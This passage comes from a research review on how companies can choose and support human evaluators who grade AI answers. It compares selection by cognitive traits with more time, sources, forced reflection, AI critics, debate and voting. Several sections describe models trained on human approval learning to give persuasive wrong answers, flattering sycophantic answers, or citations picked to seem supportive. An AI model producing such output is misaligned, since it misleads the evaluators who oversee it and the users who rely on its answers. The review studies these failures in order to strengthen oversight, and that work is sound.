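Evaluators could also practice on questions that look hard but have answers the company can verify, perhaps by running extensive tests or waiting for a study's results. Leder and colleagues found that feedback on one set of posts improved judgments of another set, so some of what people learn carries over to new examples. But those posts were very similar, and nobody knows whether the benefit would extend to questions without known answers.

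Evaluators would also need new practice material as the model changed, because the wrong answers they had learned to catch would become rarer.

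## Do working conditions matter more than traits?

Practice with feedback requires reliable labels, which a company often lacks for the hardest questions, but changing evaluators' working conditions may not. A company can give evaluators more time, show them sources, make them think before they see the AI's view, or add a second adviser who disagrees with the first. In experiments, these changes have helped about as much as hiring for a trait probably would, and sometimes more. Researchers can also assign working conditions at random, which makes their effects easier to interpret than correlations with traits.

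### More time

The most direct comparison comes from an experiment on false news that varied time pressure and measured participants' cognitive reflection. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, had 760 Americans judge 32 headlines, half of them true. About half the participants had six seconds per headline, and the rest had no time limit. The deadline lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%. Discernment, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, fell by 0.26, but the threshold for judging a headline true didn't change, so people in a hurry both rejected more true headlines and accepted more false ones.

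Participants also took a four-question Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). Discernment was 0.30 higher for someone one standard deviation above the average score than for someone one standard deviation below it. The deadline therefore reduced discernment almost as much as replacing the higher scorer with the lower scorer would. Both effects are small in percentage points. For an unfamiliar headline, the estimates imply a false acceptance rate of about 13% without the deadline and 18% with it, compared with about 12% for high CRT scorers and 15% for low scorers.

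However, the CRT gap was more than twice as large (0.66) in the pooled data from 31 experiments on false news. The deadline was also mild, since people in a pilot without a time limit took a median of 6.9 seconds. Wen and colleagues' freelancers had much less time for the amount they had to read. More time should help most when people can use it to find the answer. It may do little for someone who has already decided to trust the AI, as the results under a 30-second deadline in Shaw and Nave's experiment suggest.

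### Explanations and sources

Companies can also change what evaluators see alongside an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI system called Theta got half of the questions wrong. Some of its answers included an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

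| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discernment (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.15 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.10 |

Discernment is negative in the first two rows because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. The wrong answers therefore seemed more plausible than the correct ones.

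Explanations mainly made people more willing to agree with an answer. Sources improved their judgment, reducing agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points without an explanation and 6 points with one. Only about a quarter of participants clicked on a source, so the benefit might be larger if evaluators had to read the sources. People spent an average of 1.39 minutes on a wrong answer with sources and 0.89 minutes on one with neither sources nor an explanation.

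The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong. Forty-five participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when a source contradicted it. A model trained on human approval could learn to cite only sources that seem to agree with it. In the experiment on false reliance, the physicians often gave up correct answers after seeing such a source. It would be safer for a company to get the sources independently of the model.

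*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this by having 560 people rate the accuracy of nine AI answers from 1 to 5. A third of the answers were correct, a third slightly wrong and a third badly wrong. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third ran its own searches. About nine in ten of the search results contained a correct answer.

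| | Correct answers | Slightly wrong answers | Badly wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

The gap between ratings of correct and slightly wrong answers roughly doubled when people had search results, from 0.32 points to 0.62 or 0.74. People who searched for themselves also rated correct answers higher. Need for cognition was less useful. People who scored high on it gave lower ratings to badly wrong answers, but not to slightly wrong ones, which are closer to what a model trained on human approval would produce. They were also more confident in all their ratings.

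Evaluators can sometimes catch a wrong answer because its explanation contradicts it. Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. People agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so the three questions may also have differed in other ways. Such contradictions may also become rarer, since training on human approval made Wen and colleagues' reading-comprehension model give more consistent arguments for wrong answers.

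### Permission to say "I don't know"

Letting evaluators skip answers they can't judge may not help much, because people rarely admit ignorance when an AI answer is in front of them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro found this in five experiments, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

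In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In the last, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it would for an evaluator, and the rate of declining fell from 35% to 1%. In the experiments that didn't pay for accuracy, people with AI gave fewer correct answers (9.2%, compared with 27.5% without it). Confidence, measured in one experiment, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI.

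In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. People with AI gave wrong answers to 87–92% of the questions without this incentive and 76–81% with it, which we calculated by subtracting correct and declined answers from the total. The incentive therefore prevented about one wrong answer in ten. Because nearly all the advice was wrong, we can't tell whether the incentive made people better at judging the AI's answers or just more suspicious of them.

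Even when paid, people declined to answer only 2–8% of the questions with AI, compared with 21–41% without it. An "unsure" button may therefore do little to help evaluators who read the model's answer first. They might use it more if they had to say, before seeing the model's answer, whether they knew the answer themselves.

### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing rules are meant to stop people from accepting the first idea that comes to mind. For example, doctors sometimes have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this approach on AI advice with 199 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants looked at a photo of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation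 at once. Others used designs meant to make them think first, such as one that made them wait for the suggestion.

When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people who had to think first followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the others. But overall, the two groups chose the right ingredient almost equally often (57% and 56%). These figures imply that people who had to think first also followed correct advice slightly less often, about 67% of the time compared with 72%. Their discernment was still higher, at roughly 0.5 compared with 0.2. People who never saw any advice did best on the questions where the AI was wrong.

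The researchers also split participants by need for cognition. The table shows how often each group was right.

| | High need for cognition: ordinary advice → forced thinking | Low need for cognition: ordinary advice → forced thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Ingredient and replacement, when the AI was wrong | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% (no clear effect) |
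| Ingredient, all questions | 66% → 68% (no clear effect) | 45% → 44% (no clear effect) |

When the AI gave ordinary advice that was wrong, people who enjoyed thinking were no better than others at finding the right ingredient. Designs that forced people to think helped both groups with that choice, but only those who enjoyed thinking clearly improved on the whole decision. Buçinca and colleagues had checked for this difference because they worried that such designs would mostly benefit people who already liked to think.

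The last row gives more support for hiring by this trait. Across all questions, high scorers were right about 21 percentage points more often than low scorers, while forced thinking hardly changed either group's accuracy. Nearly all of the gap between the groups comes from questions where the AI was right. High scorers may have recognized good advice more often, or low scorers may have paid less attention. A company that looked only at questions where the AI was wrong would miss this benefit.

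More recent evidence on forced thinking is confusing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step failed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than people who considered what might fail, but neither group differed clearly from the group that did neither exercise.

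A statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants seems to contradict these results. Ghosh and colleagues report that looking for assumptions roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45), although the group that did this had the highest accuracy in the raw data. In the model, people also did better on the tasks with errors, but in the raw data they did worse. The most likely explanation seems to be that the model predicted mistakes instead of accurate feedback, which would resolve both contradictions, but the researchers describe the results as accuracy.

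The same problem affects their findings about traits. According to the published description, evaluators who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking gave less accurate feedback, but if the outcome is reversed, they made fewer mistakes. Until someone resolves this, the experiment supports neither hiring for open-mindedness nor asking evaluators about assumptions.

### Help from a critic

A company can give evaluators a second AI model that also looks for errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code.

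The critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that evaluators had rated "flawless", although most of those tasks didn't involve code. This is direct evidence that wrong answers get past evaluators in practice, and that a critic can catch some of them even if the evaluators stay the same.

The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead evaluators to reject correct code. McAleese and colleagues found that teams of people and critics caught about as many bugs as critics alone and reported fewer false ones. People therefore seem to have helped mainly by filtering out false alarms. This requires a different skill from finding errors, so the best evaluators without a critic may not be the best with one.

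A critic also has to know something the evaluator doesn't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on code and logic by Elasky and colleagues in which debate didn't help when the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### A second adviser who disagrees

Carro and colleagues tested debate with 507 people who knew little about the subject. The participants considered statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Each participant first chose between two general beliefs, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't. They then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded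 research and then lost interest.

Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for both statements in a debate, or for just one as a lone adviser. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and people with a lone adviser could ask it questions. Participants couldn't look anything up and chose again at the end. One group read a debate but then answered a different question about the same subject, to test whether they had learned anything more general. The table shows accuracy before and after.

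| | Right general belief at the start | Wrong general belief at the start | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question (89 people) | 73.2% → 70.7% | 31.3% → 47.9% | 50.6% → 58.4% |
| Lone adviser (80 people) | 60.4% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 34.4% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Only the overall improvement from debate on the same question was clearly more than chance (p = .028). In that group, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. The lone adviser didn't improve accuracy but raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

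The advantage of debate over a lone adviser is less certain than these results suggest. People in the debate group happened to start out 10 percentage points less accurate than people with a lone adviser. Afterwards they were right 9 points more often, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −6 to +24. Their final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing either. There is stronger evidence for debate's advantage in the earlier experiments where advisers could quote from a story the judge hadn't read.

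Debate helped people with wrong beliefs most, which is encouraging for a company worried about myside bias. The gap in accuracy between people with right and wrong general beliefs fell from 42 points before the debate to 26 points after it. The remaining gap is larger than the difference between debate and a lone adviser, so choosing evaluators who know the basics of a subject could matter more here than choosing how the AI presents its case.

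Rahman and colleagues (2025) had already studied prior beliefs in debates about COVID-19 and climate change, comparing judges who held mainstream views with judges who were skeptical of them. According to Carro and colleagues, debate worked better than a lone adviser in that study, but it helped people less than in the newer experiment. The earlier study's judges started with higher accuracy and probably had firmer opinions on those subjects. People may hold weaker views about supersonic aircraft, which would make them easier to correct.

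### Several judges

A company can also ask several evaluators about the same answer. Carro and colleagues combined judgments from people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving confident judges more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the second was the best result for people in any version of the experiment.

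Most of this improvement came from the debate, not the voting. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

Across the experiments that supplied these judgments, people who read a debate on the same question were right about 59% of the time afterwards. At that accuracy, the formula gives about 63%, close to the actual 62.5%. Voting therefore added about 4 points, and weighting by confidence added less than 3 more, or two more correct groups out of 72.

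Voting works better when individual judges are more accurate. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. But voting reduces accuracy when most judges share a mistake. Groups in which most people began with the wrong general belief were right 41.7% of the time after the debate, slightly less often than individuals who began with that belief.

Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. When 127 people talked in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Another 105 people discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite statements, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

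Confidence also helped identify the better judgments. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0% when they kept only judgments with a confidence of at least 85, but that excluded nearly three quarters of the judgments. Confidence may not be as useful in other tasks, since the most confident judges of the detective-story debates were right less than half the time.

### AI judges

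Companies increasingly use AI models in place of human evaluators, but debate didn't reliably help these models. Carro and colleagues tested eight. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this decline was not quite statistically significant (p = .068). Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models could already answer many of the questions, so they had little to gain.

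The researchers also told models to start with a right or wrong general belief. When Claude Sonnet 4 started with the wrong one, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, whereas people in that position had improved by 24 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to compare with those for people because the researchers told the models both to keep to a point of view and to revise it for good reasons. A model that didn't change its answer may just have been following the first instruction.

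Adding more copies of the same model didn't help either. Voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 produced no clear improvement, and making them agree on an answer lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they switched away from correct answers more often than wrong ones. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, but the judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

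### Hiring compared with changing the task

Comparing high and low scorers exaggerates what a company could gain by hiring for a trait, because it would otherwise hire average people, not low scorers. The top half of applicants scores, on average, about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants. The table uses that figure to estimate the effect of hiring only from the top half, and compares this with the effects of changing the task. The last column shows the gain in discernment where the data allow an estimate.

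| Change | Experiment | Wrong answers accepted | Gain in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire the top half on the CRT | 31 pooled experiments on false news | 27% → 20% | 0.26 |
| Hire the top half on the CRT | Sultan and colleagues (2022) | 13% → 12% | 0.12 |
| Hire the top half on need for cognition | Shaw and Nave | 80% → 68% | – |
| Remove a six-second deadline | Sultan and colleagues (2022) | 18% → 13% | 0.26 |
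| Add sources to an answer with an explanation | Kim and colleagues | 83% → 77% | 0.27 |
| Add sources to an answer without one | Kim and colleagues | 78% → 68% | 0.49 |
| Make people think first | Buçinca and colleagues | 64% → 48% | about 0.3 |
| Pay for accuracy | Marcoccia and colleagues | 89% → 79% | – |
| Pay for accuracy and give feedback | Shaw and Nave | 80% → 58% | 0.9 |
| Add an opposing adviser | Carro and colleagues | 51% → 42% (no clear effect) | – |

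Changing the task seems to help slightly more overall than selecting evaluators by trait, but the comparison is rough because a drop from 80% to 68% on a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer may be harder or easier to achieve than a drop from 18% to 13% on headlines. In the one experiment that allows a fair comparison, removing the deadline improved discernment about twice as much as hiring the top half on the CRT would have. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, payment with feedback helped about twice as much as hiring people with a high need for cognition would have.

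A company could also be more selective and hire only the top tenth on the CRT. The pooled data imply that this group would have a false acceptance rate of about 14%, half the rate for average people. But the company would need ten applicants for every evaluator, and the estimate assumes that the CRT predicts judgment as well among very high scorers as among everyone else.

Some of the conditions are also costly. More time and more judges mean fewer labels for the same money, and paying evaluators for accuracy requires questions with known answers. Sources cost little to add, but someone has to check that they are independent of the model and that evaluators read them.

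A company can both select reflective evaluators and improve their working conditions. In the time-pressure experiment, people with high CRT scores kept nearly all their advantage under the deadline, so the benefits of choosing reflective people and giving them enough time should roughly add up. Forced thinking may even work better for people with a high need for cognition, since only they clearly improved on the whole decision.

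## How reliable are the findings about traits?

A company that selects evaluators for a trait such as cognitive reflection is relying on correlations from short tests, usually taken by students or online workers. The link between reflection and judging headlines accurately has appeared in too many experiments to be due to chance. But its size is uncertain, and it may not hold for the answers that paid evaluators see. Many of the studies that found no effect for other traits could have missed a modest one, because their tests were too short or their samples too small.

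### Short tests

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. Researchers often estimate it from how consistently people answer the test's questions. Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, gave 473 online adults two four-question versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). The CRT2, an established version that needs little arithmetic, had a reliability of 0.53, and a new version had a reliability of 0.55, so almost half of the variation in scores on each came from chance.

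Noise makes a correlation look smaller than it is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose reflection and discernment have a true correlation of 0.40, the reflection test has a reliability of 0.6, and the measure of discernment has a reliability of 0.5. Researchers will then find a correlation of about 0.22 on average. They would need about 160 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 47 if both measures were perfectly reliable.

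The reflection test would be somewhat more useful to a company than the correlation of 0.22 suggests. The company benefits from how well its evaluators actually judge answers, so noise in the researchers' measure of discernment doesn't matter to it. But it still has to hire using the noisy reflection test, so the relevant correlation is 0.40 × √0.6, or about 0.31.

Longer tests are more reliable. Weatherhead and colleagues got a reliability of 0.65 by combining their two versions. *Reflective thinking predicts disbelief in God across 19 countries* reports that the three-question CRT had relatively poor reliability in most of those countries, and cites earlier work in which a six-question test was considerably more reliable. Scores can also be stable over time even when consistency between questions is low, and Stagnaro, Pennycook and Rand (2023) concluded in *Performance on the Cognitive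 Reflection Test is stable across time* that CRT scores are stable.

The choice of questions matters as well as their number. The CRT2 was best at distinguishing between people about one standard deviation below average, while the new version was best at distinguishing between those about one standard deviation above. A company that wants only the best applicants would need the harder questions.

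The two versions correlated only 0.36, or about 0.68 after correcting for noise, so they don't measure quite the same thing. They also gave different results when Weatherhead and colleagues asked people what they would do if, for example, an online influencer warned them against a medicine their doctor had prescribed. The odds that someone planned to consult official guidance or medical journals rose by about a third with each extra correct answer on the new test, while the CRT2 predicted none of the 15 behaviors examined. Weatherhead and colleagues didn't formally test whether the two versions differed, so some of this contrast could be due to chance.

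Neither version predicted what people decided to do. Participants couldn't carry out the checks they planned, and their decisions might have differed if they could have. Still, this result is a reason not to assume that someone who intends to check an answer will judge it correctly.

### Reflection or arithmetic?

Most CRT questions involve numbers, so a high score might just show that someone is good at math. *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities* (Otero, Salgado and Moscoso, 2022) combined earlier studies and found that intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69% of the variation in cognitive reflection. It found no evidence that reflection is a separate ability.

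Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, reached a different conclusion. Their team included Frederick, who created the CRT, and Attali and Bar-Hillel, who had argued that it was only a math test. They gave 4,407 people an eight-question CRT and eight ordinary math questions of similar difficulty. Scores on the two sets of questions correlated at 0.75, or 0.88 after correcting for noise. Those figures imply a reliability of about 0.85, far higher than that of the four-question versions.

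Despite the overlap, the CRT predicted some things better than the math test did, including belief in the paranormal and choices between money now and more money later. The gap was largest for trick questions that needed no math. With both scores in the same model, the CRT's standardized coefficient was 0.46, compared with 0.12 for the math test.

Meyer and colleagues then told people which answers were wrong and let them try again. The average CRT score rose from 2.7 to 3.9, and the new scores behaved more like scores on a math test. This suggests that the original CRT measures whether people notice their own mistakes. This ability is useful to evaluators because nobody tells them which of their verdicts are wrong.

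This is good evidence that the CRT measures something besides math, but most of the variation in scores is still shared with math ability. If a study links CRT scores to being fooled but doesn't measure numerical ability or intelligence, it can't show that reflection is responsible. The distinction hardly matters for evaluators who check calculations, but a CRT score that mostly reflects arithmetic would be less useful for those who check history or medical advice.

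### Familiar questions

Many people have seen CRT questions before. In *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*, Haigh (2016) found that over half of 142 online volunteers knew at least one of the three original questions. Those who did averaged 2.36 correct answers, compared with 1.48 for the others. Between 41% and 75% of the people Weatherhead and colleagues tested had seen each CRT2 question.

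People who remember a puzzle may be the ones who thought hard about it the first time, so the difference in scores between them and people who don't remember it doesn't show how much exposure helps. *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Meyer, Zhou and Frederick, 2018) followed 14,053 workers on Mechanical Turk who took the test up to 25 times. Each exposure added only 0.024 correct answers on average, and later scores predicted other outcomes just as well as earlier scores did.

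Prior exposure is therefore probably a minor problem in research. It could be a much bigger one in hiring, because job applicants have a reason to look up the answers between tests, while research participants have little. A company would have to keep writing new questions.

### Large samples and lucky findings

To learn whether a trait protects people from persuasive wrong answers, researchers have to compare how often those answers mislead people with more of the trait and people with less. This takes far more participants than showing that the answers mislead people at all.

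Suppose a persuasive explanation increases belief in wrong answers by 0.5 standard deviations among the less reflective half of participants and 0.3 among the more reflective half. If half of the participants see the explanation, a study needs about 200 people to detect the average effect of 0.4. It needs about 3,100 to detect the difference of 0.2 between the two halves, because that difference is half as large as the average effect and its standard error is twice as large. Using exact reflection scores instead of splitting participants into halves would reduce this to about 2,000, but a reflection test with a reliability of 0.6 would raise it to about 3,300.

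Experiments need somewhat fewer people when each person sees many answers. But Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery and Danry and colleagues' on deceptive explanations, which had roughly 800 to 1,200 people each, were still too small to rule out a modest protective effect.

Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 800 people split in half by reflection, the estimated difference would have to be at least 0.28 to be significant. If the true difference were 0.2, every significant estimate in the right direction would be too large by nearly 40% or more.

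Testing many traits also creates false findings. Hubeny and colleagues examined 15 traits and three weaknesses, which makes 45 combinations. If no trait mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result with p below .05 would be about 90%. Repeating the study is a good remedy because a given combination has only a 1 in 800 chance of producing a significant result in the same direction twice by luck. The four traits that predicted discernment in both of the team's studies are therefore more credible than a trait that did so in one.

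The same problem arises when researchers look for exceptional people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people and AI models try to change listeners' opinions on policy. Of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders, three were significantly above the AI average before any correction for multiple tests. About 16 would have passed by chance if every human had been exactly as persuasive as AI, so the three results don't show that anyone was exceptionally persuasive.

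### Who takes part?

Paid evaluators may differ from research participants in experience, training and motivation. Companies may also have screened them, which leaves less variation for a trait to explain. If a trait correlates at 0.30 with discernment among all applicants, it will correlate at only about 0.19 among those in the top half on that trait.

Recruitment websites let researchers select people by their listed expertise, but these listings can be unreliable. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, a specific person or people in general. On the recruitment site Prolific, people who listed English language as an area of expertise got 68.5% right, and people who didn't got 69.0%. Seven local linguistics students averaged 80.8%, although the difference from the online workers could be due to chance (p = .104).

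Linguistic knowledge may still be useful despite this result. Prolific offered "English language" as a category, which Hartmann took to mean linguistics, but many participants probably understood it more broadly. Too few people with a linguistics degree met the study's other requirements to limit the study to them. All the annotators were women aged 20 to 27, so the results may also differ in a more varied group.

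Selecting people by performance looked better, with the 20 chosen annotators averaging 78.5% accuracy. But Hartmann chose them partly by their scores on the same comments, so some of that advantage is luck. Each person judged only 48 comments, so even if everyone had a true accuracy of 69%, the top half would average about 74% by chance.

Some participants now let AI answer for them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey in July and August 2025 and recorded when people copied its text or pasted in text from elsewhere. They suspected AI use by 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, though everyone on Prolific denied using it. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people.

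These estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Prolific is about 3% to 19%, and Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm who had used AI. They asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use it and flagged none of them. Their participants didn't appear to use AI agents that can fill in a survey on their own, which weren't widely available at the time.

Researchers don't always remove AI-written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey of people who collect data this way. Of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers, 44 had noticed some from AI, and six of those 44 had included them without special treatment.

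Participants' use of AI could badly distort research on reflection, because chatbots are very good at the CRT. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer as people with different levels of reflection. It got every question right on both four-question versions of the test, even when playing the least reflective people. A participant who pastes the questions into such a model will look extremely reflective.

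Participants who use AI both to answer the reflection test and to check the claims in the main task will look reflective and hard to fool. If 8% of participants did this and scored 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else on both measures, they would create a correlation of roughly 0.15 even if reflection had no effect. Participants who use AI on the reflection test but then accept whatever the experiment's own chatbot tells them will make reflection look less protective than it is.

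Older experiments on headlines, such as Pennycook and Rand's, predate ChatGPT, so they don't have this problem. It is a serious concern for recent online experiments, especially those that used Mechanical Turk.

### Deliberate falsehoods and unintended errors

In most experiments on AI answers, researchers told a model to argue for something false or planted an error themselves, but a company has to worry about unintended mistakes. Wen and colleagues studied wrong answers that arose from training on human approval, but they didn't measure their evaluators' traits.

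*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides examples of unintended errors from current models. It tested AI agents on 50 unpublished physics problems, most of which an expert could solve in about a day or less. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used the starting conditions from a related paper instead of those given in the question. On another, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used published formulas for five dimensions when the problem had four.

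Someone who looked up those formulas would have found them in a real paper and might have been reassured. To catch the mistake, an evaluator had to know that the formulas needed changing, so knowledge of physics would probably matter more than reflection. Experiments that use only deliberate falsehoods can't measure how well a trait protects people against errors like this.

Models have also become more persuasive. Danry and colleagues used explanations from GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models. Hackenburg and colleagues compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved listeners' opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved them 4.6 points more.

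AI seems to have won mainly by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Listeners barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

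These listeners were giving opinions on policy, and nobody had asked them to check facts, so evaluators paid to find errors should do better. But the result raises doubts about estimates from older models. If an answer contains more claims than anyone has time to check, careful evaluators may lose much of their advantage.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether 14 listener characteristics changed AI's advantage over human persuaders. Only two did after correction for multiple tests. The advantage was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position (8.7 points, compared with 3.7 among those who were more favorable) and among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4). The first difference may be partly because people who disagreed had more room to change their minds. The researchers measured changes of opinion, so neither result shows who was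 better at rejecting false claims.

### When the answer key is wrong

Every estimate of who was fooled depends on the gold labels. These are usually reliable for news headlines and CRT problems, but less so as models become more capable than the people who write the labels.

When Chandra and colleagues first marked the answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, several looked wrong. The physicists who had supplied the problems then looked more closely and found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these, Astra's answers to those problems turned out to be right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

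An evaluator who had accepted those answers at first would have seemed gullible. If three of the original solutions had been wrong, the key would have marked four of Astra's answers as wrong, three of them mistakenly. A perfect evaluator would have accepted those three and rejected the fourth, for a recorded false acceptance rate of 75%. An evaluator who made the same mistakes as the physicists would have had a lower recorded rate.

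Taking a majority vote doesn't necessarily solve this. In Hartmann's study, the best model got 94.5% of the pronouns right and the human majority got 86.2%. Those figures imply that when only one of them was right, it was the model at least 70% of the time. Using the majority vote as the gold label would have marked most of those correct model answers wrong.

Hartmann's own labels were also open to dispute. The instructions classed words like "everyone" as plural, but many participants treated them as referring to people in general, and Hartmann revised the categories because of their comments. Accepting the participants' reading on the three affected comments would have raised the selected annotators' average from 78.5% to 79.7%.

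Random labeling errors mostly add noise, which makes traits look less important than they are. Errors that experts tend to share are worse, because they can make the most capable evaluators look like the easiest to fool. Besides planting errors in verified answers, researchers can use proofs that a computer can check, or ask experts to recheck the answer key wherever a strong model disagrees with it, as the physicists did. But rechecking only the disagreements will miss any mistake that the model and the experts share.

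## Would choosing different raters change what a model is rewarded for?

Based on the available estimates, hiring evaluators for a trait despite these doubts would probably reduce the reward for convincing wrong answers only slightly. A slight reduction can still matter when evaluators are almost evenly split between a wrong answer and a correct one, because training amplifies their preference for one over the other. The calculations below are illustrations that combine figures from different experiments with invented examples.

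### From a trait to a reward

If need for cognition follows a normal curve, the top fifth of applicants score on average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people switched to an AI adviser's answer about 3.9 percentage points less often for each standard deviation higher they scored on this trait. The top fifth would therefore switch about 5.5 points less often than average applicants. If earlier screening has narrowed the spread of scores to 0.6 times the population's, the difference would be only 3.3 points.

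In Wen and colleagues' experiments, RLHF raised the false acceptance rate by 18 to 24 points, so hiring might offset a seventh to a third of that increase. But the two measures aren't strictly comparable. Wen and colleagues counted only wrong answers that people accepted, while Jones and colleagues counted how often people gave up their own answer after talking to an adviser that might be right or wrong. The 5.5 points may therefore reflect only a general reluctance to accept answers, right or wrong, which wouldn't help an evaluator who compares two answers.

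This optimistic example assumes that the whole effect is better judgment and that it carries over to comparisons point for point. The model initially gives a correct answer half the time and a persuasive wrong one otherwise, and the company trains it with β at 5. The table shows how often evaluators prefer the wrong answer and how often the model gives it after training.

| | No selection | Top fifth of a screened pool | Top fifth of all applicants |
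|---|---|---|---|
| Very persuasive wrong answer | 60% → 88% | 56.7% → 79% | 54.5% → 71% |
| Slightly persuasive wrong answer | 52% → 60% | 48.7% → 44% | 46.5% → 33% |

In the first row, wrong answers still get more reward than correct ones after the company selects its raters, and training still makes the model wrong more often than before. In the second row, selecting raters shifts the higher reward to correct answers.

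The most convincing wrong answers affect what a model learns more than typical ones do. Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. If the chosen raters reject many less convincing wrong answers but still rate the most convincing ones highly, the average reward for wrong answers will fall, but the model's incentive to produce convincing ones will stay much the same.

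### Three evaluators instead of one

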